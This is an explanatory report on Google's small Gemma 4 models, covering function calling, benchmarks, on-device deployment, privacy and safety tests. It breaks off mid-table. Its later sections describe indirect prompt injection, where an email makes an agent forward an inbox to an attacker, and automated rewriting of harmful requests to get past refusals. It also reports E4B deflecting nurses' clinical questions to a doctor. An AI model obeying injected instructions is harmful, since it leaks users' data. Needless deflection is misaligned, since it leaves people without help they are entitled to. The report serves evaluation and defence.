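### One request from declaration to answer

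The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* illustrates the format with a request for a train ticket. The app first places a declaration of a function called "search_train" in the system prompt. A full declaration contains the function's name, a description of what it does, and the name and type of each argument. The user asks for a train ticket, the model responds with a question about the destination, and the user answers Rome.

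The model then writes a short reasoning trace and a call, which consists of an opening marker, the function's name, two arguments (from Athens, to Rome) and a closing marker. Google's *Gemma 4 Prompt Formatting* lists three pairs of these markers, for declarations, calls and results. Another special token replaces the quotation marks around text, so the app can't mistake a comma or bracket in a station's name for part of the structure.

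The format resembles JSON, the usual way for programs to exchange structured data, but argument names have no quotation marks, and several calls can follow one another with nothing between them. vLLM therefore includes a translator written for Gemma 4.

The technical report's example ends with the call. A working app stops the model at that point, extracts the function name and arguments, checks them, and runs its own search code. If the search finds a train at 9:10, the app adds this result to the conversation, keeps the reasoning trace, and runs the model again. The model then writes a normal sentence about the 9:10 train. It can't book the ticket, because the example declares only a search function.

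The example also contains a mistake, because the user never named a starting city and nothing else in the printed conversation mentions Athens. Google may have written the example by hand, but real models make the same kind of error. If the app runs this search, the user may get a believable timetable for the wrong city. The model should have asked where the journey starts, or the app could have supplied the phone's location.

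Errors can also come from the function the model calls. In Google's demonstration with E2B, a dummy weather function returns 15 degrees and sunshine for every city. E2B reported that weather for Tokyo, then told a user in Seoul that the weather sounded great for running.

### What constrained decoding can't fix

Small models sometimes get the format wrong, for example by leaving out a bracket or inventing a function name. Constrained decoding prevents this. Before the software draws each token, it sets the probability of every token that would break the format to zero. It then scales up the probabilities of the remaining tokens so that they add up to one:

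new probability of token t = p(t) / (sum of p over all permitted tokens)

LiteRT-LM supports this method, and Google's *Bring state-of-the-art agentic skills to the edge with Gemma 4* (2026) promises "structured, predictable outputs every time," which concerns the form of the output. The mistaken train search would pass because "Athens" is valid text. A list of permitted stations would rule out a misspelled name but not the wrong city.

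The scaling can also change whether the model calls a function. Suppose the model gives a 70% probability to asking a question and 20% to starting a call. If the format permits only calls, the 20% becomes 100%. The developer can avoid this by also permitting a plain answer, but small models may still call functions too readily.

Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, measured this effect on three Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Each request came with ten tools, and in half the cases none was suitable. The constrained models could choose only one of the ten names or "None". For the smallest model in English, with answers limited to one line, the constraint raised correct tool choices from 16.5% to 43.0% but cut correct refusals from 59.0% to 35.5%.

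Lee also found that constrained models gave clearly fewer correct refusals than models that could write freely in four of the six combinations of model and language, and clearly more in none. When the constraint turned a wrong refusal into a right one, it mostly did so by making an unreadable answer readable. Lee did not test Gemma, whose training may make it more or less prone to the problem.

### Agent Skills and Mobile Actions

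Google demonstrates function calling in AI Edge Gallery, its free app for running models on Android phones and iPhones. The app's Agent Skills feature uses E2B or E4B, while a similar-looking feature, Mobile Actions, uses a much smaller model called FunctionGemma.

A skill is a package that adds one ability, such as searching Wikipedia, showing a map or making a QR code. According to Weinmeister's *On-Device AI with the Google AI Edge Gallery and Gemma 4*, each skill has a text file with a name, a description and instructions, but the app puts only the names and descriptions in the system prompt. When a request matches one of them, the model invokes that skill, so the prompt doesn't have to include the instructions for all the others.

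Most of the work then happens in ordinary code. A skill can run JavaScript in a hidden web page or call functions of the phone's operating system, which at launch covered emails and text messages. Users can add skills from a community gallery, a web address or a file. Google reports that LiteRT-LM can process 4,000 input tokens across two skills in under three seconds on a GPU, so reading the instructions adds only a short wait.

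The model runs offline, but the skills may need an internet connection. The Decoder's *Google's Gemma 4 puts free agentic AI on your phone* notes that the built-in tools do. Skills that contact outside services also raise privacy and security questions.

Mobile Actions controls the phone itself, for example by switching on the flashlight, creating a contact or opening the Wi-Fi settings. It runs on a version of FunctionGemma that Google fine-tuned for this fixed list of actions. FunctionGemma has 270 million parameters, about an eighth of E2B's effective count. A quick response from Mobile Actions therefore doesn't show how well E2B handles function calls.

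### Google's customer-service tests

In Tau2, a language model plays a customer, and the model under test has to help by calling functions and following a company's rules. In the telecom tasks, the customer can also change settings on a simulated phone, so the model has to guide someone else through some of the steps. Terminal Bench Hard consists of difficult jobs on a computer's command line. The technical report gives these scores, with thinking on for the Gemma 4 models:

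| Test | E2B | E4B | 12B | 31B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tau2, airline | 31.0 | 52.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 39.0 |
| Tau2, retail | 34.6 | 67.1 | 77.6 | 86.4 | 6.6 |
| Tau2, telecom | 19.7 | 18.4 | 54.4 | 69.3 | 3.1 |
| Terminal Bench Hard | 3.0 | 8.0 | 18.0 | 36.0 | 4.0 |

E4B solves two thirds of the retail tasks, about twice as many as E2B. In telecom, both models solve one task in five, and the 12B model scores almost three times as high as E4B.

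Google has published inconsistent Tau2 scores for the small models. The three scores in the report average 28.4 for E2B and 45.8 for E4B, but the model card lists averages of 24.5 and 42.2. For the larger models, the card and the report match. Google's product page also lists lower retail scores, 29.4 for E2B and 57.5 for E4B. The Decoder published the same two numbers on launch day, so they date from April.

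The most likely explanation is that Google retested the two small models after launch and put the new results only in the report. Averaging the old retail scores with the report's airline and telecom scores gives 26.7 and 42.6, still above the card's averages, so at least one other score per model must have changed too.

Bug fixes may have caused the improvement in scores, but this is a guess. The Decoder's *Gemma 4 gets a stealth update that fixes tool calling bugs* describes an update to all sizes that Google released without renaming the models. Google also accepted dougreid's *fix(chat_template): update SI and tool call handling*, which changes E4B's chat template, the script that assembles the prompt.

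Differences of a few points on Tau2 mean little. In the results Google published with the update, the 31B model scored 77.6 on the retail tasks after the fixes, almost nine points below its score in the technical report, so the two tests must have used different settings.

### Ten steps at 90% each

An agent that gets most steps right can still fail most of its tasks. If each step succeeds with probability p and the agent can't recover from a mistake, a task of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. With p = 0.9, a ten-step task succeeds about 35% of the time.

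| Success per step | 3 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 86% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 97% | 90% | 82% |

Real agents don't follow the formula exactly. An error message can prompt the model to try again, which raises the chance of success. But a search from the wrong city returns an ordinary timetable with no error message, so later steps build on the mistake.

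In *T1-Bench*, Winata, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between single steps and whole tasks. They had models serve simulated customers who wanted to book flights, hotels, restaurants and other services, and ran each task three times. E2B made 94.6% of the required calls and supplied 86.1% of the required arguments, but it passed all three attempts on only 28.4% of tasks and at least one on 56.0%. E4B was more consistent, passing all three on 35.6% of tasks and at least one on 54.7%.

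Performance fell steeply as conversations involved more kinds of service. With eight or eleven kinds, every model, including the large commercial ones, failed every task. Having many functions to choose from seems to hurt performance even within a single service. Food and dining had 15 functions, the most of any service, and the models passed an average of only 3.5% of its tasks, even with three attempts.

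E2B and E4B came surprisingly close to much larger models on this benchmark. Claude Opus 4.6 passed all three attempts on 34.5% of tasks and GPT-5.4 on 21.0%. The small gap is probably due more to the scoring than to the models' abilities. An attempt passes only if it reproduces the outputs of the reference calls exactly, so a sensible alternative search can count as a failure, but unnecessary calls aren't penalised. Gemma 4 26B simulated the customers, which may also have favoured models from the same family.

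### Switching on the wrong device

In a home-automation test, the same models did much better at some of an agent's tasks than at others. *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model* (Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including 4-bit versions of the Gemma models, on data from a real household and a real office. It scored five tasks separately.

| Job (percentage correct) | Cases | E2B | E4B | 12B | Claude Sonnet 5 |
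|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognize the general type of request | 36 | 83.3 | 91.7 | 86.1 | 94.4 |
| Classify a request about managing the home | 28 | 89.3 | 96.4 | 89.3 | 92.9 |
| Choose the device and command | 116 | 56.0 | 81.9 | 95.7 | 99.1 |
| Plan an automation | 50 | 46.0 | 50.0 | 76.0 | 84.0 |
| Write the automation's code | 50 | 34.0 | 80.0 | 84.0 | 100.0 |

E4B roughly matches Claude Sonnet 5, a large commercial model, at sorting requests into categories, but falls well behind at planning, which requires working out several connected parts at once. E2B is weak at everything except sorting requests.

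E2B's most serious problem was issuing commands when it should have done nothing. In 39 of the device requests, the user named something the building didn't have. The prompt told the models to return an empty list in such cases and gave the example of a request to turn off a television in a home without one. E2B issued a command anyway in 34 of the 39 cases (87.2%). Its average score of 56% therefore combines about 60 correct responses to the 77 possible requests with only five to these 39.

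Constrained decoding would have prevented few of these errors. The nine models issued 70 commands in response to impossible requests, and 53 of those named a device that was in the building but was not the one the user meant.

The long prompt may have made the task harder. It listed every device in the building and averaged about 28,000 tokens, a length at which E2B makes more mistakes than E4B even on simple lookups. A phone app with ten functions would need a far shorter prompt, but the result is still a good reason to test an app with requests it can't fulfil as well as ones it can.

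An app can also make some of these decisions without the language model. *Selection Is Retrieval, Abstention Is Not* (Lee, 2026) tested a simple text search that matched Korean and English requests to 70 local actions. On its own, the search returned the closest action even when none applied, and it wrongly chose a local action for 134 of 150 requests that should have gone to a server. Adding a separate check for whether any action applied reduced these errors to 12.

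Shortening the list of actions also helped. When a request was worded differently from the action's description, the search found the right action 51% of the time among 70 options and 82.5% of the time among seven. Lee's system doesn't use Gemma, but a developer could put a similar check and shortlist in front of E2B.

### Training for a fixed set of functions

Developers who need only a few functions can fine-tune a small model for them. In *Extending FunctionGemma for Practical On-Device Mobile Function Calling*, Rezagholizadeh and Samiee (2026) did this for 15 phone actions, including calls, text messages, screenshots and screen brightness. They generated about 9,500 example conversations with a larger model, trained on 90% of them and tested on the rest. They counted an answer as correct only if the function names and all arguments matched exactly.

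| Version of FunctionGemma | Google's phone actions | The 15 new actions |
|---|---|---|
| General version | 58.8% | 29.3% |
| Google's Mobile Actions version | 90.3% | 17.2% |
| Trained on the new actions | 60.2% | 76.5% |
| Trained on both sets | 82.3% | 76.5% |

Fine-tuning worked well only for actions in the training data. On new actions, Google's specialized version did worse than the general one, apparently because it kept calling functions from its training data. A developer who adds a function later may therefore have to retrain the model on the full set of functions.

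The 76.5% score understates how well the retrained model would work in practice, because most of its errors were missing optional settings that the app could fill in with defaults. When Rezagholizadeh and Samiee allowed for those, the version trained on the new actions scored 100% on them, and the version trained on both sets scored 96%. However, a single model wrote both the training and the test conversations, and real users phrase requests less predictably. Every test conversation also had a correct call, so the scores don't measure whether the model would decline an impossible request.

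The retrained model takes up 286 MB, about a ninth of the E2B download. In the researchers' demo app, it still took about 13 seconds per request on the CPU of a Pixel 8 Pro. The first pass through the model, which produces the function call, took about nine of those seconds.

There is less evidence on fine-tuning E4B, and it is less encouraging. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) tested E4B as a coding agent on 24 programming tasks that needed only small fixes. It solved five. The total was still five when E4B ran inside a more elaborate agent program, and when that program used an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained for the job. Open-ended programming is much harder to cover with training examples than 15 phone actions, and 24 tasks are too few to detect a modest gain.

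### How autonomous the models are

Google says in its launch post that Gemma 4 is capable of "multi-step planning, autonomous action, offline code generation" without specialized fine-tuning. In The Decoder's trial of the Gallery app, E2B, running on a phone, opened a mood tracker in response to an ordinary message that didn't tell it to use that skill. This confirms part of Google's claim, but it involved only one choice and one call.

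The claim is much weaker for longer tasks. In the coding tests, E4B stopped on its own after an average of about ten function calls and two minutes, far inside the time limit, so it didn't fail for lack of time. On another set of tasks, it succeeded in 8 of 48 runs. Scores on Terminal Bench Hard were also low, at 8% for E4B and 3% for E2B. Even the Gallery app relies on a specially fine-tuned model to control the phone.

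Software problems can add to the models' own errors. A user report on E2B's download page, *Chat template may re-inject prior-turn reasoning during multi-turn tool use*, says that the chat template may put reasoning from earlier turns back into the prompt, which can make the model repeat itself word for word. A single call would never trigger this fault, so a developer has to test whole conversations to find it.

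An app can give these models more freedom when a mistake would do little harm. If E2B opens the wrong map or draws a bad chart, the user sees it at once and can ask again. Before the app buys a ticket, sends a message or unlocks a door, it should show the user the exact function and arguments and wait for approval. In the train example, this step would have shown the user "Athens" before they paid.

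## Where the models are run and what for

An Android app can include its own copy of E2B or E4B, or it can send prompts to a model already installed on the phone. The choice determines who updates the model, whether the developer can retrain it and which phones the app works on. On other computers, the user or a website usually downloads the model.

| Route | Who updates the model | What it needs | What the developer can change |
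|---|---|---|---|
| Own copy in the app, with LiteRT-LM | App developer | For E2B, a 64-bit Arm phone with 6 GB of RAM and 2.6 GB of storage | Everything, including the weights |
| Android's shared copy (Gemini Nano 4) | Google | One of seven phones | Prompts, functions and output settings |
| E2B build for the Pixel's TPU | App developer | A Pixel 10 phone and 3.11 GB of storage | Prompts and settings; new weights need a new build |
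| Web page | Website's developer | A browser that can use the GPU, and a download of about 2 GB | Everything |
| Laptop, with llama.cpp or Ollama | User | About 3 GB of memory for E2B at 4 bits | Everything |
| Raspberry Pi 5 | Whoever runs the board | About 1.5 GB of free memory for E2B, 3.1 GB for E4B | Everything |

### An app with its own copy

LiteRT-LM loads the model from a file that belongs to the app, so a phone with two apps that use E2B this way stores the model twice. The E2B file is too big for the app's installation package, so the app has to download it separately. *Gemma on Android* (Mayol, 2026) gives the minimum hardware as a 64-bit Arm phone with 6 GB of RAM.

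The app's developer decides which version of the model runs. When Google fixed function-calling bugs without renaming the models, apps with an older copy kept the bugs until their developers replaced the file. The model's behaviour stays the same until the developer replaces it, so an update can't break a prompt that the developer has already tested. Supplying the model file is also the most practical way for a developer to run a fine-tuned model on phones.

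### The copy that Android apps share

AICore is an Android system service that keeps a Gemini Nano model on the phone and runs it for any app that calls it. Developers use it through ML Kit, Google's library of AI functions for apps. Google's *Overview of the ML Kit GenAI APIs* lists functions for summarizing, proofreading, rewriting, describing images and processing speech. An app can also send its own prompts, declare functions for the model to call, and set the temperature and maximum answer length. It can't change the model's weights, which other apps also use.

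If the phone already has the model, the app needs no large download, but the developer has to accept Google's limits. AICore runs a request only while the app is in the foreground. Google doesn't allow requests even from a foreground service, which lets a music player keep playing while the user does something else, so an app can't transcribe a long recording while the user reads email. AICore also limits how many requests an app can make in a short period and how much battery it can use over a longer one, such as a day. The app has to handle refused requests, for example by waiting longer before each retry.

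Phones also have different generations of Nano. In April, Google said that Gemini Nano was available on more than 140 million devices, but those had older versions. In November, the list of devices that accept custom prompts had 27 device models with nano-v2, 39 with nano-v3 and seven with nano-v4, Google's developer name for Gemini Nano 4. An app can check which version a phone has, which is useful because Nano 4 Fast's longer answers, for example, could overflow a text box designed for Nano 3.

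### Gemini Nano 4 has shipped on seven phones

Google previewed both versions of Gemini Nano 4, Fast (E2B) and Full (E4B), in April, as 9to5Google reported in *Google previews Gemini Nano 4 for Android AICore, coming this year*. The first phones with Nano 4 went on sale that summer. *Want Google's smartest Gemini features?* (Keverenge, 2026) lists the Pixel 11, 11 Pro, 11 Pro XL and 11 Pro Fold, and Samsung's Galaxy Z Flip 8, Z Fold 8 and Z Fold 8 Ultra. Google's list still had the same seven phones in November, and it doesn't specify whether each one runs Fast, Full or both.

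石井 (2026) reported on 6 November, in *Pixel 11「Gemini Nano 4（プレビュー）」ついに展開*, that a preview of Nano 4 had finally reached the Pixel 11. The change was a new switch in the developer settings that unlocks preview models, not the phone's first access to Nano 4. Developers previously had to join a Google group and register as beta testers. The AICore app also contains code for a test screen that shows the model's speed and has controls for the system prompt, temperature and thinking mode.

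Gemini Intelligence, which is easy to confuse with Nano 4, is Google's name for a group of AI features on high-end Android phones. Li reports in *Gemini Intelligence requires Gemini Nano 3, Google lists first Nano 4 phones* that these features require 12 GB of RAM, a flagship chip and Nano 3 or later. One of them, Rambler, turns hesitant, repetitive speech into clean text. In August, only the Pixel 11 phones supported Rambler, and Samsung's Nano 4 phones did not. In November, Thirumalai (2026) announced in *Gemini Intelligence* an expansion to phones including the Pixel 10, with Rambler among the new features. Google lists the Pixel 10 under Nano 3, so Rambler apparently doesn't need Nano 4.

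### The fourfold speed and the 60% battery saving

In *Announcing Gemma 4 in the AICore Developer Preview*, Chou and Chang (2026) promised a model "up to 4x faster than previous versions" that used up to 60% less battery. The previous version, Nano 3, shares its architecture with Gemma 3n (Google, 2025). Android Authority tested the preview and measured only a doubling of speed. Its results did support Google's claim that E2B was three times as fast as E4B, with a measured ratio of 3.6.

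Boone and Rathi (2026), in *The Pixel 11 series*, claim that the Pixel 11's Tensor G6 chip runs AI tasks up to 3.5 times faster than the previous chip and uses up to 3.5 times less energy. These figures reflect both the new model and the new chip, whose TPU has 50% more computing power. If the model alone made the phone up to four times as fast, as Google claimed in April, the two together should do better than that, but Google's figure for the phone is lower. The comparison is rough because these are "up to" figures from different tasks.

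Using 3.5 times less energy means using 1/3.5, or 29%, of the original amount, so the claimed saving has risen from 60% in April to 71%. The new chip probably accounts for some of the increase. It is unclear what Google measured. Android Authority links the figures to background tasks such as notification summaries and voice transcripts, but a footnote in the launch post describes streaming YouTube video over Wi-Fi. Streaming isn't a language-model task, so the footnote may belong to another claim.

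The best-supported figure is a doubling of speed on the same phone. The speedup may be larger on a Pixel 11. The only evidence for the battery saving is Google's own claim.

### A separate build for the Pixel's TPU

In July 2026, Google released a version of E2B for the TPU, the AI accelerator in its Pixel phones. In *Lokales KI-Modell*, Stegmüller describes a 3.11 GB package for the Pixel 10 series and says the development kit for the Tensor chip was still in beta. This version lets an app run a Gemma 4 model on a Pixel 10, even though the phone's shared model is Nano 3.

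The TPU build is about 20% larger than the general LiteRT-LM file and works on only one family of phones. To reach Samsung or Xiaomi owners too, a developer has to maintain the general version as a second build. After fine-tuning, the developer has to convert the new weights for the TPU before the phone can use them.

### Browsers, laptops and small boards

A web app can run E2B without an installation, but first-time visitors have to wait for about 2 GB to download. That wait is reasonable for a tool they use every day but hard to justify for a single question. On a laptop, users choose the program, model file and compression level, and the file stays unchanged until they replace it. This suits people who want to try fine-tuned versions from different developers.

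A slow board such as the Raspberry Pi 5 could label a day's photos overnight or turn a sensor log into a short report.

### Speech, summaries and control of the device

ML Kit offers transcription, translation and speech synthesis. In July, Google's *Overview of the ML Kit GenAI APIs* listed the higher-quality transcription mode as available only on the Pixel 10, while most Android phones used an older speech model. An app with its own copy of E2B can transcribe on many more phones, but it has to cut recordings into 30-second clips.

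The small models write usable summaries but drop details. The Android Authority reviewer asked for a one-sentence summary of a report in which customer satisfaction rose from 78% to 85% while survey responses fell by nearly half. Nano 4 Fast kept the explanation that the smaller sample might be biased but left out the numbers. Nano 4 Full included how much responses fell but not the possible bias. An app that summarizes reports should therefore let users open the original with one tap.

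Google also suggests using the models to classify text. In one of Chou and Chang's examples, the model checks a comment against a forum's rules and returns "true" or "false" with a reason. The app needs only a few words of output, so even E4B responds quickly. The app's developer can measure accuracy on comments that people have already judged.

At an event in India, Google showed offline agents on a Pixel 10 that planned trips, suggested recipes and controlled smart-home devices. *Google's latest Pixel AI push keeps your data on your phone* (Bonggolto, 2026) also mentions offline maps of shops and an app that helps mechanics spot defective car parts in photos. The article gives no error rates, though a garage would need to know how often the model misses a defective part. For smart homes, the test by Kasnesis and colleagues, in which E2B often issued the wrong command, is more informative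 than Google's demonstration.

### Reading tables in financial documents

Alonso and Lapata (2026), in *A Table Is Worth 64 Tokens*, tested E4B on 1,044 questions about financial documents. A typical document had four pages and three tables, and most questions required a calculation. The model could reason before answering, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference exactly.

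When the tables were given as text, E4B answered 35.5% correctly. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B scored 39.6%, Gemma 4 26B A4B 44.2% and Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of Google's cloud models, 44.5%. E4B's median output was 790 tokens, compared with 4,958 for Qwen and 6,316 for Gemini. At E4B's speed on a Galaxy S26 Ultra, 790 tokens take 36 seconds and 4,958 would take almost four minutes.

Alonso and Lapata also replaced the tables with images at five resolutions. In a two-step version, the model first picked the tables it needed from the small images and then received those tables at full resolution.

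| How E4B received each table | Correct in one step | Correct in two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 35.5% | 36.3% |
| Image, 1,089 tokens | 35.5% | 35.2% |
| Image, 529 tokens | 35.2% | 35.6% |
| Image, 256 tokens | 32.9% | 35.6% |
| Image, 121 tokens | 29.9% | 34.9% |
| Image, 64 tokens | 23.1% | 35.2% |

At 64 tokens, E4B could no longer read many of the numbers but could still identify the relevant table. The two-step method recovered almost all of the lost accuracy and used a third fewer tokens in total than reading every table at full resolution in one step. An app could use this method without retraining the model.

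These were clean black-and-white images with a uniform typeface. A phone photo of a creased page would probably give worse results. The researchers also left E4B out of a second test, on documents of about 100 pages and 80 tables, because its context window couldn't hold them and a reasoning trace.

### An Assamese version of E2B

Assamese is a language of north-eastern India with little text online. Gemma's tokenizer splits its words into many pieces, so each sentence takes longer to process and fills more of the context. Phukan (2026), in *AssameseLM-E2B*, added about 12,000 Assamese tokens to the vocabulary, which reduced a 16-word example sentence from 43 tokens to 24.

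Phukan then trained E2B on half a billion tokens of Assamese books, news and web pages, using a single GPU with 48 GB of memory. Most of the training updated an adapter. The ordinary token embedding and the output layer needed full training because the new tokens started with random values. E2B also has per-layer embedding tables, in which each new token needs another 8,960 numbers. Phukan doesn't list these tables among the fully trained parts, so it is unclear how much the new tokens benefit from them.

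Comparing the two models requires some care, because they divide text differently. The usual measure, perplexity, reflects how uncertain the model is about each token. It rose from 57 to 146, which looks like a failure. But each new token covers more text and is therefore harder to guess. Bits per byte corrects for this:

bits per byte = number of tokens × log₂(perplexity) ÷ bytes of text

For the same 337,084 bytes of text, stock E2B needed 55,383 tokens and the new model 35,107:

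Stock E2B: 55,383 × 5.82 ÷ 337,084 ≈ 0.957

AssameseLM-E2B: 35,107 × 7.19 ÷ 337,084 ≈ 0.749

Fewer bits per byte is better, so the new model predicts Assamese about 22% more efficiently than E2B. It also needs 37% fewer tokens, so it would write Assamese about 1.6 times as fast if both models generated the same number of tokens a second. The paper's headline claim of a nearly fivefold reduction in tokens is relative to Llama 3.2 3B, not E2B. Llama still predicted the text slightly better than the new model, at 0.742 bits per byte.

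The evidence that the model became a better assistant is weaker. Phukan fine-tuned it on 29,319 instructions and tested how well it answered questions from supplied passages. It scored 96.7%, against 49.2% for stock E2B, averaged over six measures that include correct citations and clean formatting. However, the test had only ten prompts, another language model (Claude Opus 4.6) graded the answers, and 8,000 of the training examples were for this kind of task.

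Two of the ten prompts had no answer in the passages. The fine-tuned model declined to answer both, while stock E2B made up answers. These two prompts account for almost 17 points of the gap. The project shows that one person with one rented or borrowed GPU could adapt E2B to a neglected language, but a school or newspaper should test the result on its own questions before relying on it.

### Food photos on a Pixel 8 Pro

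Mayol wanted an app that would identify the foods on a plate and return them as a structured list. Mayol used a fine-tuned Gemma 3n, not Gemma 4, so that model's speed isn't evidence of how fast the current E2B runs. Knowing about the difficulties is still useful to anyone considering a fine-tuned model on a phone.

A computer with 31 GB of RAM ran out of memory while converting the model for phones, so Mayol had to add 72 GB of swap space, which uses the disk as slow extra memory. Once it worked, the conversion took about 30 minutes. With a newer version of the Transformers library, it finished without an error message but produced a model that generated nonsense.

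On the phone, the GPU version crashed at start-up. The CPU version was stable but took several minutes per photo and used about 3 GB of RAM. The model also repeated its list in a loop, so the app had to extract the entries and delete the duplicates. Mayol used MediaPipe, an older Google runtime, and hasn't tried the app with LiteRT-LM, which might avoid the crash.

Google's unmodified Gemma 3n had already recognized food on the same phone, so the fine-tuning was optional. Mayol advises skipping it whenever the official model is good enough.

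### Choosing a model for an expense app

Suppose a company wants an app that lets travelling employees photograph receipts, often while offline, and fills in the shop, date and total. Its finance department also wants to ask questions about 100-page reports full of tables.

For the receipts, the app needs the finest image setting, or small print will be unreadable. With instructions, the prompt comes to about 1,400 tokens and the answer to about 80. On a Galaxy S26 Ultra's GPU, leaving out the time to encode the photo:

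E2B: 1,400 ÷ 3,808 + 80 ÷ 52 ≈ 1.9 seconds

E4B: 1,400 ÷ 1,293 + 80 ÷ 22 ≈ 4.7 seconds

Both models are fast enough, so the developer has to weigh E4B's extra 2.8 seconds against its fewer mistakes. If an employee notices a wrong entry and takes 20 seconds to correct it, E4B saves time only if it reduces the error rate by more than 2.8 ÷ 20, or 14 percentage points. If the mistake goes unnoticed and an accountant later spends ten minutes fixing it, a reduction of half a point is enough. E4B makes fewer errors on document benchmarks, but those benchmarks score text across whole pages. The developer should compare the two models on a few hundred of the company's own receipts and count wrong totals separately.

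E2B is the better choice for memory, because E4B needs about twice as much and could force other apps to close on an 8 GB phone. The app should also include its own copy of the model, since few employees will own one of the seven phones with Nano 4.

The long reports need a cloud model because LiteRT-LM accepts only 32,000 tokens, and the reports in Alonso and Lapata's second test were typically about 100,000 tokens long with their tables written as text. Gemini 3.8 Flash could process them whole, but it answered only 45% of the questions correctly, or 49% with the two-step method, so the finance department would still have to check every figure against the table it came from.

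The company should start with E2B for receipts and show the photographed total beside the number the model read, so the employee can compare the two. If too many wrong totals still get through, the company can offer E4B on phones with at least 12 GB of RAM. Questions about reports can wait until the employee is online.

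## Privacy and safety when the model runs locally

When E2B or E4B runs on a phone, the phone's processor does all the computation, so the user's prompts, photos and recordings don't need to leave the device. If they stay there, Google can't store them, train on them or lose them in a breach. But the app running the model can still send the prompt text to any server the phone can reach.

### Three ways data can still leave

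Agent Skills, the Gallery app's add-on abilities, can send data off the phone, although Google says they run "entirely on-device". In Google's first example, the model picks search words on the phone and the skill sends them to Wikipedia's servers. If someone asks whether two medicines are safe together, Wikipedia's operator receives the names of the medicines and the phone's IP address. The skill's code determines whether it sends anything else.

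An app can avoid this by keeping its reference material on the phone. *MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) describes an Android app for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar that stores 63,650 passages from 87 clinical guideline documents in about 275 MB. A small search model finds the three most relevant passages, and E4B writes an answer that cites them. After the initial set-up, the app works without a connection and no question leaves the device.

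Testing an app in flight mode shows that the model runs locally, but logging is harder for a user to detect. The app has the plain text of every prompt and answer, and it can save them, attach them to a crash report or upload them once the phone reconnects. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* leaves this problem to developers and encourages them to follow local privacy rules and build privacy protections into their apps.

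A hybrid app answers easy requests on the phone and sends difficult ones to a server. If each request has a 10% chance of being sent, someone who makes 20 requests has an 88% chance of sending at least one (1 − 0.9²⁰). The difficult requests may also be the most private, such as a long medical letter. A server often needs the earlier conversation to understand a follow-up question, so text that the phone processed locally may be sent too. The app should ask before it sends anything and show the user exactly what it will send.

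### Hostile instructions in an email

An agent that reads email or web pages is also exposed to indirect prompt injection, in which a stranger puts instructions in the text it reads. *Engineering Robustness into Personal Agents with the AI Workflow Store* (2026) gives the example of an agent that searches an inbox for a friend's recommendation of a place to stay. If the agent reads a malicious message during the search, it may forward the inbox to the attacker. Running the model locally doesn't prevent this, because the data leaves through the agent's own email function.

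*INFUSE* (2026) tested 19 models on 40 long tasks with 56 attack scenarios, in 41,824 runs. A substantial share of the attacks succeeded, and greater capability alone didn't make a model resistant. Models rarely refused the hostile instructions openly, and safety filters designed for chat were poor at catching them. Adding warnings to the agent's own instructions was the most effective single defence, although it affected some models' usefulness more than others.

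There appear to be no published success rates for such attacks on E2B or E4B. *RAISED* (2026), which trains models to resist such instructions, used Gemma 4 12B. E2B tends to issue smart-home commands when it should do nothing, which is a discouraging sign. Until someone tests the small models, developers should assume that some attacks will succeed, which is another reason to require the user's approval before an agent sends anything.

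### What Google tested

Google DeepMind says it filtered child sexual abuse material out of the models' training data at several stages and used automated methods to remove certain personal information. Google also removed examples of unsafe or toxic answers from the data used later to train the models as assistants. It added examples of hedging and refusal, which made the models less likely to invent facts.

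The technical report lists five kinds of content that Google's policies aim to prevent:

- child sexual abuse and exploitation
- dangerous content, such as promoting suicide or giving instructions for causing real-world harm
- sexually explicit content
- hate speech
- harassment, such as encouraging violence against people

Google checked the models' safety with automated tests and human reviewers. It ran the tests without safety filters, which are separate programs that block bad requests or answers. That is the right test for a downloadable model, because anyone who runs it can leave the filters out. Google reports "minimal policy violations" at every model size, large improvements over Gemma 3 and 3n, and few unjustified refusals.

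The report gives no figures for these tests, so "minimal" could mean one violation in a thousand prompts or one in fifty, and a developer can't tell whether E2B did worse than the 31B model. The statement also covers only text and image prompts, although E2B and E4B accept speech too.

### Independent tests of harmful requests

*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) tested one model from each generation. The first test used 400 harmful requests as written. In the second, software repeatedly rewrote the requests to get past the model's refusals and kept the most successful version of each type. The table shows how often each model answered with harmful content, as judged by another language model.

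| Model | Original requests | Rewritten requests |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 7B | 5.2% | 21.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.2% | 19.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 11.3% | 33.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 4.6% | 12.3% |

This supports Google's claim of an improvement over Gemma 3, at least for the largest model. The gain was greatest for cybercrime, where the success rate of rewritten requests fell from 83% to 2%. Rewritten requests for misinformation, which isn't among the five kinds of content on Google's list, still succeeded 53% of the time. The figures are rough because Mitra ran the rewriting software only three times per model, and a larger judge model agreed with just 34 of the 46 "harmful" verdicts it checked.

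The small models may refuse more often than the 31B model. *SSP-Bench* (2026) found that 6.2% of answers from Gemma 3 1B were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for 4B, 15.6% for 12B and 14.5% for 27B. The larger models tended to give an ethical warning and then provide the harmful content, while the 1B model refused. Gemma 4 was trained differently, so the pattern may not carry over.

Low rates of unsafe answers from small models also need checking by hand. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) points out that small models' answers can be shorter, less fluent and more prone to failure, which may make automated safety tests less valid. For example, a test might count a garbled answer to a dangerous question as safe even though the model never refused.

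### Wrong medical advice

A model can also cause harm by answering a reasonable question badly. Ren gave both small models 312 clinical cases written by nurses in Kenya, without the stored guidelines. A judge model, which Ren had compared with physicians' ratings, found potentially harmful advice in 26% of E2B's answers and 16% of E4B's, compared with 6% to 9% for the larger Gemma 4 models.

A small model may be more likely than a large one to refuse a malicious request, but it is also more likely to give a nurse the wrong advice.

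Ren then tested E4B and its predecessor in the full app. With the original prompt, E4B often told the user to see a doctor, which is little help to a nurse in a clinic. Ren rewrote the prompt to address the user as a clinician and require concrete first steps.

| Model and prompt | Deflected the question | Key facts included | Potentially harmful | Dangerous answers out of 312 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
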